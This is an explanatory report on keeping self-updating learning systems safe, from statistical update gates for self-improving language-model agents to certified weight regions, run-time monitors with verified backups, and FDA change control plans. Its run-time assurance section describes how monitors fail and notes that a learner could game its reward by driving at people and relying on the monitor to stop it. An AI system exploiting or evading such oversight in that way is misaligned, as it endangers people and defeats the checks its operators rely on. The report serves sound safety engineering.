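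Many developers accept an update whenever it scores higher than the current version. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested this rule on language-model agents that revised their own prompts, memory and procedures over thirty rounds. Each agent had only 200 validation examples per dataset. On average, about 46% of the accepted updates were not improvements.

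A statistical gate demands more evidence. In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues require a learning algorithm to satisfy

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here *D* is the data, *a*(*D*) is the policy or model that the algorithm produces from it, and *g* measures undesirable behavior, with any value above zero unacceptable. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm may return an unacceptable result at most 5% of the time. Such algorithms are called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

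A typical Seldonian algorithm uses part of its data to choose a candidate and the rest to calculate an upper bound on *g*. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and a fielded system would keep its current version. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this test to the training of language models.

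The same approach can test for improvement, which researchers call high-confidence policy improvement. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) calculates a lower bound on the gain:

(new average − old average) − *z* × *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation, *n* is the number of test results, and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose a new version of the warehouse robot delivers two more loads per shift, with a standard deviation of 20. After 100 test shifts the bound is −1.3, so the gate rejects the update. After 400 it is +0.4, and the gate accepts. If the engineers had picked the best of thirty candidates on those same 400 shifts, *z* would rise to about 2.9, and the gate would reject it again.

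Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm on simulated diabetes treatment, where a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which implies a rate below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. It found improvements with three to six months of data.

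Ideally a gate would evaluate a new policy before anyone runs it. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does this with records from the old policy, giving more weight to histories that the new policy is more likely to produce. The weight is a product with one factor per decision, so it can become very large. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to make each of 100 recorded choices, that history gets a weight of almost 13,800. A few histories then dominate the estimate, and the engineers need far more data. The records also contain no evidence about actions that the old policy never took.

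Some checks use approximate statistics because they require less data. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm only "semi-safe" if its bound comes from a *t*-test, which assumes that sample averages are roughly normally distributed. This assumption is least reliable for rare accidents, where an assessor most needs it to hold.

Even if a gate accepts only 5% of bad updates, most of the updates it accepts can be bad. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 updates, only 10 of them real improvements, and the gate accepts 8 of those 10. If it also accepts 5% of the other 990, or about 50, then 86% of the accepted updates are bad. Gao and colleagues therefore limit the share of accepted updates that do unacceptable harm. Their gate, TRUST, treats each validation example as a bet, with a stake that starts at 1. The stake grows when the new version does clearly better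 than the old one and shrinks when it does clearly worse. If the update is unacceptable, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the update is acceptable.

| Gate | Average final gain, points | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score wins | 23.6 | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE, which controls errors in each round | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
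| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14% |

These are averages over three datasets and two language models. TRUST ended with the highest gain although it rejected most of the real improvements, probably because it seldom had to recover from a bad update. Its formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the experiment's settings, it ensures only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates lose ten points or more. It also requires a correction for reusing the validation examples, and Gao and colleagues do not know how to determine the right one from data.

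*Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) sets the stricter goal of limiting the probability of *ever* accepting an update that is not an improvement. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, one version of that method accepted three updates and another accepted none, so a robot that used such a check would learn almost nothing new.

An error budget can cover an unlimited series of updates. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, gives update number *k* a share of the budget proportional to 1/*k*². With a total of 5%, the first update gets about 3% and the thirtieth about 0.003%. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the first would need about 3,500 clean trials and the thirtieth about 10,300. All thirty would need about 254,000 trials, compared with 192,000 if the engineers divided the budget equally among them, but equal division would leave nothing for later updates.

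Quality can decline even if the gate makes no errors. Most gates tolerate a small loss because it is hard to prove there is none, and these losses can add up. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this problem under the name "bio-creep". Balachandran's budget prevents false approvals, but not a series of real losses that are each within the tolerance. Engineers can prevent such a series by comparing every candidate with the version they originally tested, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

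### Limiting how often the versions disagree

Engineers can also limit the damage without knowing which of two answers is right. If the new version fails where the old one succeeded, the two must have acted differently. Therefore

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of inputs on which the versions differ

If the robot fails in 0.1% of encounters and the update changes its action in 0.05% of them, the new failure rate is at most 0.15%. The engineers can check the second figure by running both versions on about 6,000 randomly chosen recorded encounters. Nobody has to label the recordings. If the two versions always choose the same action, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the update changes the action in less than 0.05% of encounters. If the 0.1% figure also holds with 95% confidence, the total of 0.15% holds with at least 90% confidence.

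The allowance accumulates with each update, so after thirty updates that each change 0.05% of actions, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1% + 30 × 0.05% = 1.6%, sixteen times the original rate. The actual rate may be much lower, since some changes will be improvements and others will undo earlier ones, but the bound includes every change as if it were a new failure.

The same limit means that one update can lower the failure rate by at most 0.05 percentage points, here from 0.1% to 0.05%. In the earlier example, 5% of encounters were with people in a new kind of vest, and the robot missed 2% of those people. Cutting that miss rate to 0.1% means changing the robot's behavior in at least 0.095% of all encounters, nearly twice the allowance. The engineers could raise the allowance to let the robot learn about the vests, but that would permit an equal amount of harm.

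If they instead compare every version with the original, the bound stays at 0.15% no matter how many updates there are. But the robot may then never differ from the original in more than 0.05% of encounters over its whole lifetime, which was previously the limit for one night's learning.

Software teams already use limits like this. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) reports that users of the system often require a new model to be no worse than the old one and not too different from it, since a large difference usually calls for investigation anyway.

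When the versions disagree too often, people using Balachandran's method label only a sample of the disagreements, because inputs on which the versions agree don't contribute to the difference between them. If the versions differ on 1% of inputs and the engineers want to rule out an increase of 0.05 percentage points, this takes roughly a hundredth as many labels as labeling inputs at random. The guarantee fails if the choice of what to label depends on how an encounter turned out, for example if a team labels cases because customers complained about them.

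Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models, including language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters trained to classify text. It approved 56% of the harmless updates without any labels. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random labeling. The results also show that an engineer's intuition about an update can be misleading. Storing the weights at lower precision barely changed accuracy, but halving the rank of the final weight matrix, another change meant to reduce computation, typically lowered accuracy by 14 points.

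The method's guarantee allows its interval to miss the true value in at most 5% of runs, but under sudden artificial shifts in conditions it missed in about 16%. Restarting the calculation on recent data reduced the miss rate to 6.5%.

The basic bound also works badly for continuous outputs, such as a robot's speed, because two versions will rarely produce exactly the same number. Balachandran's alternative uses the average size of the difference, but it assumes that a small change in output can cause only a small change in harm. That assumption fails when a robot has barely enough distance to stop, because a slightly higher speed could cause a collision.

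### When one decision changes the next input

The disagreement bound assumes that both versions face the same inputs. But an update can change where the robot goes, as when it learned to use the side aisle, and recordings of the old version contain no data from those new places.

The bound therefore has to cover a whole episode, such as one delivery. If any randomness affects both versions equally, they follow the same path until they first disagree, so the share of deliveries that fail can rise by at most the share in which the versions disagree at least once. If a delivery takes 1,000 decisions and the versions disagree on 0.05% of them, up to half of all deliveries could contain a disagreement. A limit that seems strict for single decisions is then too loose to be useful for deliveries. The bound is useful only if the disagreements are concentrated in a few deliveries or are much rarer.

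Limits on the probabilities of actions have the same problem. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) note that an earlier method, SPoRt, gives a bound on accident risk that becomes meaningless over long episodes. SPoRt allows a new policy to make any action at most a fixed factor more likely. Even a factor of 1.01 compounds to more than 1,000 after about 700 decisions, so an original accident risk of 0.1% per episode would give a bound above 100%.

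Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring complete histories, each covering one day of treatment. This is sound, but each history counts as only one piece of evidence, however many decisions it contains.

### A certified region of weights

The earlier example of a robot whose speed depended on a single weight had a safe range, from 0 to 1, and any update within that range was safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for such a range in every weight of a network at once. The method works as follows:

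1. The engineers state a property, such as a minimum accuracy on the old task.
2. The algorithm gives every weight an interval around its current value. Together the intervals form a box.
3. For each test example, it calculates the worst output that any weights in the box could produce.
4. It widens the box while penalizing any shortfall from the required accuracy. The penalty rises when the box violates the requirement and falls when there is room to spare.
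5. It calculates a final certificate from actual accuracy, because the search uses a smooth approximation.
6. During later training, it moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest end.

The third step uses interval arithmetic. If a network multiplies an input of 1 by two weights in turn, and each weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the output lies between 0.81 and 1.21. The whole calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

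The guarantee holds for any training data and any learning algorithm, so even planted data cannot break the certified property. It also closes the gap that Bakman and colleagues found in black-box tests. A box large enough to include a harmful training step also includes the harmful output, so the calculation would detect it.

Because the test examples are only a sample, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues lower the certified accuracy to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, they lower it by about 3.9 percentage points. To certify a failure rate below 0.1% this way, engineers would need about 1.5 million examples, even with no failures.

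For such low rates, counting clean examples would take much less work. Suppose the engineers choose the box first and then draw 3,000 random examples. If the interval calculation shows that no weights in the box fail on any of them, every version in the box has a failure rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. One test would then cover all 1,500 versions from the warehouse fleet, as long as they stayed in the box. But this method applies to single decisions, such as whether a person is in the picture. The published experiments certify average accuracy, which is a much looser requirement.

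In those experiments, the method was generally competitive with ordinary defenses against forgetting, including elastic weight consolidation. One network, with two small convolutional layers and one further layer, learned to recognize handwritten digits two at a time, and the method constrained every layer. In a test with photographs, the whole of a larger network, ResNet-18, learned the first task, but only its final classifier learned the later ones. In the language tests, frozen commercial and open models turned text into lists of numbers, from which a single added layer learned to detect hate speech or classify sentiment. The certified minimum for the old task was useful in these tests, but accuracy on the new task sometimes fell slightly.

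The box can leave the system very little room to learn. In one digit experiment, accuracy on the second task was only 20%. It reached 73% when the algorithm had examples of the second task in advance and could leave room for the weights that task needed to change. Engineers have no advance examples of an unexpected event in a warehouse. The search also tended to widen the intervals of weights that hardly mattered, so the largest boxes were not the most useful. With several tasks, the weights have to stay where all the tasks' boxes overlap, which leaves even less room unless the engineers keep old data and calculate a new box.

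The main obstacle to using the method on larger networks is that interval arithmetic does not track how quantities are related. If a network calculates a number between 0.9 and 1.1 and then subtracts it from itself, the true answer is 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These overestimates accumulate from layer to layer. In a deep network, the early layers can end up with almost no freedom to change, which in practice leaves learning to the last few layers. Computing time is a smaller problem. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds with the method and 16 seconds with ordinary training.

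Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that regulators could use these certificates in change control plans, which set out permitted updates in advance. But a certificate would cover only the stated property, not how well the system performs the new task or any harm that the engineers left out.

### Certifying every dangerous choice

SafeAdapt extends the method to systems that act. The engineers list every state in which some action is dangerous, and the algorithm finds a range for each weight. As long as every weight stays within its range, the policy ranks a safe action first in all the listed states. Because the list is complete, changing inputs are no longer a problem for the listed dangers, whichever states the updated policy visits.

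The certificate uses a test of the total probability that the policy gives to safe moves. For example, a robot on a grid might have four possible moves, three of them safe. If the safe moves have a combined probability above 75%, at least one of them has more than 25% and the dangerous move has less. The robot always takes the most probable move, so it takes a safe one.

Anisimov and colleagues trained policies to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, then moved the holes and retrained the policies. All of them mastered the new map. The table gives their safety on the old map, averaged over ten runs.

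| Training on the new map | Dangerous positions with a safe choice | Trips without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 88% | 10% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

In a second game, where the player had to avoid poisoned apples, the two unprotected methods chose a safe action in only 93% of dangerous positions. Every trip was still safe, because the policies happened not to visit the positions where they would have chosen an unsafe one. An assessor who watched only complete trips would have found nothing wrong.

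These worlds are tiny, with at most 64 squares on the lake. Nobody can list every dangerous state of a warehouse this way, although engineers might manage it for a simplified model. The certificate also covers only the old map, so a policy could keep the certificate and still fall into a hole on the new map.

### Reusing an old proof

Engineers can let the network learn without restriction and then prove the property again. Verification programs do this by calculating rough bounds on the output. If the bounds are too rough to prove the property, the program splits the problem into cases, according to whether a particular unit is active, and tries again. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that saves the tree of splits from verifying the old network and starts with the most useful ones when verifying the new network. In the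 paper's small worked example, this cuts the number of bound calculations from nine to three.

On image classifiers, their tool was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch, and on networks for aircraft collision avoidance it was 3.8 times as fast. That helps with an occasional update, but even with a 3.8-fold speedup, checking the fleet's 1,500 versions would take as much work as about 395 full verifications. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses proof work when the network stays fixed and the questions about it change, so it is more useful for frozen systems.

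In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) try to preserve the proof during training. Their certificate gives a permitted range for every neuron, and the ranges in each layer guarantee those in the next, so a checker can examine one layer at a time. While the network learns, a penalty discourages changes that would break the certificate. If the certificate breaks anyway, the algorithm loosens some ranges where the proof allows, or adjusts the weights.

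The method kept every verified property on four datasets, where ordinary continual learning often lost some. But the networks were small (one had six layers of 50 neurons), and the properties were narrow. One property required another network's answers to stay stable under tiny changes to 25 chosen images, which guarantees nothing about other images.

Limits on weights can be applied to much larger systems when no proof about behavior is required. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) updated language models of up to 27 billion parameters in a compressed form, which stores each weight as one of a few rounded values. Each weight could change only within the range that rounds to the same value, so an operator could recover the released model exactly by removing the update. Liu and colleagues do not claim that tests of the released model still apply to the updated one. In one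 of their runs, training had gone badly wrong, and forcing the weights back into their ranges left the model unable to predict text.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it guarantees | Data it needs | Largest system shown | Room left for learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting | A limit on one version's failure rate, at a stated confidence | Fresh labeled trials for each version, or a much larger set for reuse | No limit in principle | Any change that passes |
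| Statistical gate | A limit on the chance or share of bad approvals | Scored trials or records of the old policy | Agents built on current language models | Any change with enough evidence, though the gate may reject most improvements |
| Disagreement limit | A limit on how much the failure rate can rise | Unlabeled inputs, or whole episodes for systems that act | Language models with 1.4 billion parameters | No more improvement than the harm it permits |
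| Certified box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | The property holds for every version in the box | One labeled sample per task | A small network in full, or the last layer of a large one | Only inside the box, which shrinks with each task |
| Certified box, Anisimov and colleagues | A safe choice in every listed state | A complete list of dangerous states and actions | Grids of up to 64 squares | Only inside the box |
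| Certified ranges for neurons | Each verified property still holds | A formal statement and proof of each property | Small networks | Changes that keep or repair the certificate |
| Incremental verification | Proof or disproof of the property for each version | The formal property and the old proof | Small image and collision-avoidance networks | Any change that passes |

An operator could combine several of these checks. An update to the robot's person detector that stays inside a certified box could take effect the same morning. If the update falls outside the box, the operator could compare it with the tested version on recorded deliveries, have people label the disagreements, and run full trials only if the result is still unclear. During these checks, the robot would use its old weights and continue to miss people in the new vests.

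## Limiting harm while the system learns

Any check on updates will sometimes pass a bad one, and a drone that loses part of a rotor has to adapt within seconds, before anyone could test its new behavior. Engineers can limit the harm in both cases by letting the system learn while a separate component blocks its dangerous actions. This component can be simple enough to verify even when the learning system is too complex to verify.

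### A verified backup for an unverified learner

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call this approach run-time assurance. The basic design has four parts:

- The *primary controller* does the useful work and proposes every action. It can be a neural network that keeps learning.
- The *backup controller* carries out a simple maneuver that engineers have verified, such as braking to a halt.
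- The *safe set* contains the states from which the backup can still prevent harm.
- The *monitor* predicts the state to which a proposed action would lead and checks whether that state is in the safe set.

A system can be outside the safe set before anything has gone wrong. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, and no brakes could stop it in time.

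*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule as a one-line formula. The monitor allows a proposed action if it keeps the system in the safe set for the next time step. Otherwise, the backup takes over. A system that starts in the safe set stays there because the monitor allows an action only if the backup would still work afterward.

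F-16 fighters carry such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with a human pilot as the primary controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The F-16's backup is always this maneuver, which engineers can verify in advance and pilots know from training.

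Designers also have to decide when to return control to the primary controller. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger has passed, which can make the machine jerk between braking and driving. A latched system waits for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that choose the safe action closest to the proposed one instead of switching controllers. These filters behave more smoothly but need more computation.

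Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the backup never gives up control once it has taken over. Their version can return control to a neural controller and retrain it online after it proposes a potentially unsafe action. They applied it to a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and to an artificial pancreas, among other systems. Retraining changes only the neural controller, so the guarantee from the monitor and the backup still holds.

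### Stopping distances for the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving toward a stationary person, and its learned controller keeps proposing a speed of 3.6 meters per second. The robot brakes at 2 meters per second squared, as before, so it needs 3.24 meters to stop from that speed. Ten times a second, the monitor calculates how far away the person would be after one more step.

| Time (s) | Distance now (m) | Distance after one more step (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Result |
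|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.24 | Proposed action goes through |
| 0.1 | 3.64 | 3.28 | 3.24 | Proposed action goes through |
| 0.2 | 3.28 | 2.92 | 3.24 | Backup brakes |

The robot starts braking 3.28 meters from the person and stops 4 centimeters short. One more step at full speed would have made a collision unavoidable. A real monitor would leave a larger margin.

This calculation does not use the robot's learned weights, so the monitor would prevent the collision even after an update invalidated the earlier proof about stopping in time. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the primary controller changes. A single verification of the monitor, sensors and brakes could therefore cover all 1,500 versions in the warehouse fleet, though only for this kind of collision.

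This works only if the monitor's information does not come from the learner. If the monitor gets the person's position from the same neural network that keeps learning, an update that makes the network miss people in new vests also makes the monitor miss them. A laser scanner that measures the distance to any object would avoid this problem.

Engineers also have to decide what the robot should learn when the backup takes over. If the reward depends only on speed and collisions, the robot can score well by driving straight at people and letting the monitor stop it. A penalty for each intervention would discourage this habit, which would be very dangerous if the monitor failed. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller rather than replace it.

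Braking is a good backup for this robot because the robot is safe when it stands still. An airplane cannot stop in midair, so its backup might be to circle in clear airspace. Finding a safe set can be much harder for systems that have no simple maneuver that is safe everywhere.

### HRL's reflexes

Safety and monitoring was the fifth core capability DARPA wanted from L2M, and HRL's project approached it in two ways. The first was a reflex module, which broadly resembles run-time assurance. It checks whether the controller's next actions would lead to a catastrophe and, if so, takes over for a short sequence of actions before returning control. But it searches for a new escape maneuver each time instead of using a verified backup, and HRL intended it to predict emergencies with a learned model.

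Prediction was the hardest part. HRL first tried to predict deaths in Space Invaders, an Atari game in which the player dodges enemy fire, by comparing the current screen with screens stored from shortly before earlier deaths. A pixel-by-pixel comparison predicted none of the 50 deaths in the test. Comparing compressed versions of the screens predicted 47, but also raised so many false alarms that Pilly describes the agent as "over-reactive".

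HRL then trained a model of the game to predict deaths. The model was right most of the time, but this meant little because deaths are rare. If one frame in 1,000 is fatal, a model that never predicts death is right 99.9% of the time. When HRL penalized missed deaths more heavily, the model caught just over half of them, but more than 80% of its alarms were false. When HRL also labeled the 40 frames before each death as dangerous, the model caught nearly 90% of the dangerous frames, and about 80% of its alarms were correct.

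Those figures are for predictions one step ahead, which is too little warning for a reflex. Performance dropped when the model predicted further ahead, though Pilly reports that it could still meet HRL's target of 50% at ten steps.

To test the whole module, HRL therefore replaced the model with a second copy of the game, which played out possible actions in advance to show exactly what would happen. The agents began untrained, and HRL compared three runs with reflexes to three without over the first 25,000 training iterations.

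| Game | Deaths with reflexes | Reward with reflexes |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 25.3% fewer | 24.7% higher |
| River Raid | 41.0% fewer | 3.9% higher |

A real car has no perfect copy of the road to predict from, so these results show what reflexes might achieve if predictions were perfect. The size of the effect is also quite uncertain, because there were only three runs per condition.

Even with perfect prediction, about three-quarters of the deaths in Space Invaders and three-fifths of those in River Raid still happened. One possible reason is that HRL's search favored action sequences in which the agent survived and scored well over a limited number of steps. It did not require them to end in a state where the agent could remain safe, so the agent could dodge one bullet and finish in the path of another. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a backup maneuver to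 end in such a state, for example at a standstill.

In an earlier trial on four games, reflexes raised the reward most for untrained agents. That is encouraging, because a system is likely to make its worst mistakes when a task is new to it.

Pilly also proposes reflexes as protection against bad software updates. A car that had driven in the countryside for a long time would have learned a model of local conditions. If it received a new driving policy trained in a city, it could use the model to check the policy's actions and trigger a reflex when one looked dangerous. This would help in situations that the developer had not tested. But the model would also be a learning system, so an assessor would have to check whether it had forgotten anything.

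HRL later included reflexes in its complete driving system and made them more sensitive for the month-18 evaluation. Sample efficiency rose about 2.5-fold, but performance relative to single-task experts did not improve. Pilly suspects that the reflexes kept the car safe but slowed learning. HRL had enlarged another component at the same time, so the comparison cannot isolate the reflexes' effect. The team left reflexes out of the final grid-world test, partly because the agent could not brake.

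### An instinct trained on collisions

The second approach used an "instinct" network from the IT University of Copenhagen to protect a policy while it learned a new task. Its developers tested it in Safety Gym, a simulator in which an agent has to complete tasks without running into hazards. They first trained the instinct network on reaching a goal, then used it to protect an agent that was learning either to press the correct button or to push a box to a target.

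For comparison, the developers trained one policy from scratch and another that had practiced the goal task but had no instinct. They repeated the experiment ten times for each new task. While learning, the policy with the instinct hit substantially fewer hazards than either of the others. It scored slightly lower on the button task because it moved more carefully, and about the same on the pushing task.

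The instinct did not prevent every collision, and Pilly attributes the remaining ones to randomness in the task and imperfect training. It could also restrict the agent too much, leaving it unable to move when hazards blocked its way to the button.

Because the instinct is a trained network, an assessor would have to rely largely on testing its behavior. But if engineers froze it after training, they could test it once and use it with many versions of the learner. For the driving system, HRL trained the instinct with a deliberately aggressive driver so that its training would include many collisions before deployment. This is a sensible way to address the shortage of examples that had made deaths hard to predict in the Atari games, though the instinct may still not recognize dangers that aggressive driving does not produce.

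### "Learn burn" rewards a fast recovery

HRL had presented "learn burn" as a measure of safe adaptation, but as *Lifelong Learning Metrics* defines it, it measures only the speed of learning:

average slope of the learning curve after each change ÷ slope of the trend over the whole lifetime

Suppose two cars encounter snow for the first time. One car's score drops from 80 to 20, then rises 60 points back to 80 over the next learning block. The other's drops only to 75, then rises 5 points back to 80. If both cars improve by an average of 5 points per block over their lifetimes, and snow is the only change they encounter, their learn burns are 12 and 1. The first car has the steeper curve because it did so badly at first, and it may have crashed many times before it recovered.

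The specification also appears to interpret the result backward. By the formula, a value above 1 means that the system learns faster after a change than on average, but the specification treats such a value as a sign of slow learning and counts it as a failure. Learn burn remained among the supplementary measures, which the specification calls less "fine-tuned" than the main five. Of the supplementary measures, the evaluators had tried only the one for performance recovery, which was unsuccessful.

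The evaluators could have measured harm in the driving tests simply and directly by counting collisions per hour of driving during the learning blocks. They could then have reported the rate for the worst lifetime as well as the average.

### Assurance that continues after delivery

Five months after announcing L2M, DARPA presented plans for another program, Assured Autonomy, which focused mainly on safety. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017) cites a RAND estimate that conventional testing could take 11 billion miles and 500 years, and cost $6 billion. The program was to develop proofs, simulations and monitors for systems with learning components, rather than rely on testing alone.

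Its central idea was continual assurance. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), defines this as assurance of safety and correct function that developers provide "provisionally at design time" and that is then monitored and re-evaluated in operation as the system and its surroundings change. This differs from an ordinary certificate, which stands until someone reviews it.

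The program aimed to develop dynamic assurance cases, which software could re-evaluate while the system operates. Neema separates ordinary evidence from "conditional evidence", which counts only while certain assumptions hold. Some teams would identify the assumptions, and others would build monitors to check them.

The claim that the warehouse robot detects people in time might depend on camera tests in good light. If a sensor detects that an aisle has gone dark, the software would stop counting those tests as evidence. The robot would then slow to a speed at which its laser scanner alone gives enough warning, and could speed up again when the light returned. After an overnight update, the software could likewise stop counting the old detection tests until the new version had passed a check.

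This is much better than leaving an outdated case in force, but it works only for changes that someone has anticipated. If nobody wrote down that the tests assume ordinary clothing, the arrival of new vests would not affect the claim.

Neema gave bidders a set of targets for illustration:

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that the methods can verify | 10+ dimensions, no learning components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learning components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learning components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learning components |
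| Computing overhead of monitoring | None given | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | None given | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | One-tenth | One-hundredth | One-thousandth |

The last target would leave only 10 to 100 physical trials. If a system completed 10 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 100 trials without a failure, it could still be as high as about 3%. Nearly all the assurance would therefore have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors, and a mistake in their assumptions could easily go unnoticed in so few trials.

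In the first phase, a team from Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota demonstrated run-time assurance on Deep Taxi, a Boeing platform for autonomous taxiing. They gave a learning component a simulated defect, and the monitoring system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that run-time assurance can contain a known fault. It is weaker evidence about faults that arise from learning in the field, because the engineers knew the defect in advance. It also does not show how often the monitor would miss a dangerous fault or intervene unnecessarily.

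### Relearning the limits of a changed vehicle

A monitor's guarantee applies to a model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it is invalid if the real vehicle differs significantly from that model. Suppose part of the warehouse floor is wet, and the robot can brake at only 1.5 meters per second squared. From 3.6 meters per second, it now needs 4.32 meters to stop. The monitor still uses a stopping distance of 3.24 meters, so braking begins only 3.28 meters from the person. The robot hits the person at about 1.8 meters per second, even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed.

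Engineers could assume wet floors everywhere, but then the robot would brake too early on dry ones. Or they could measure how the robot behaves and adjust its limits to match. DARPA took this second approach in a later program, Learning Introspective Control, which it announced in *Enabling Military Systems to Adapt to the Unexpected* (2021). The program was for vehicles, ships, robots and drone swarms that are damaged or modified. For example, a radar dish on the roof can make a truck more likely to tip over.

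According to DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), the system would compare the vehicle's behavior with a learned model. If the two differed in a way that threatened stability, the system would adopt new control rules, recalculate the safe operating limits and inform the operator. DARPA planned to start with a small Army robot on a course with slopes and several surfaces, including sand and gravel. Teams would get the details of the course only shortly before each test, so they could not train their systems for it.

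In the warehouse, such a system could detect the weaker braking and raise the stopping distance to 4.32 meters. But the monitor would then depend on a braking estimate the robot had learned, and a faulty sensor could make that estimate wrong. DARPA warns that with one established method of adaptive control, a sensor fault can make the system adapt in ways that damage it. If a fault made the brakes appear to deliver 2.5 meters per second squared, the calculated stopping distance would fall to 2.59 meters, and the robot would brake too late even on a dry floor. Engineers could reduce this risk by letting the system tighten its limits automatically but requiring a separate check before it loosens them.

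### Late warnings and false alarms

A monitor can act only on what its sensors detect in time. If a person steps out from behind a shelf 2 meters ahead, a robot moving at 3.6 meters per second cannot stop in time, even though the monitor's last check found nothing wrong. To prevent such a collision, the monitor would have to limit the robot to about 2.8 meters per second at every blind corner in case someone is behind it.

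Some kinds of harm may come with no useful warning. If the robot learns to stack boxes in a slightly unstable way, a stack might fall a week later, even though every sensor reading while it was stacking was within the monitor's limits.

Wider margins can make up for some of this uncertainty, but they cause more unnecessary stops. The monitor in the example assumes that people stand still. To allow for someone walking toward it at 1.5 meters per second, the robot would have to start braking about 5.9 meters away instead of 3.2. Many people will be standing still or walking away, so much of this extra braking is unnecessary. The robot also never practices driving at full speed within that distance, even if it could learn to do so safely.

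False alarms can cancel the benefit of learning. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 288,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the robot stops unnecessarily about 29 times. At 20 seconds per stop, it loses nearly ten minutes. If learning saves two seconds on each of 200 deliveries, the total gain is less than seven minutes. The warehouse would have done better with a slower robot that rarely needed the monitor.

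People may also switch off a monitor that interrupts them too often. In a study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false intervention would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers therefore gave "do no harm" and "do not interfere" priority over preventing collisions. For example, the system must not take over during landing or aerial refueling. The designers also asked pilots to fly toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded from the results that the system would not be a nuisance if it intervened only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

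Such a threshold is harder to choose for a controller that keeps learning. Each update can change the distance at which the controller would brake on its own, so a monitor that rarely interrupted one version may interrupt a later version constantly.

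## What regulators require when behavior changes after approval

Engineers can retune a monitor after every update, but the operator also needs permission to run the updated system. The rules differ across medicine, aviation, defense and European AI law, and only some allow a system to change without a new approval.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device on the US market normally has to submit it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. In December 2022, Congress created an exception in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a change control plan together with the device, and if the FDA authorizes both, it can make the planned changes without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024)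 suggests that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. A description of the modifications says what the manufacturer intends to change.
2. A modification protocol says how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the delivery of updates.
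3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, reports that the final guidance largely kept the draft's required parts and types of change. The most noticeable difference was the title, which now covers AI in general instead of only machine learning.

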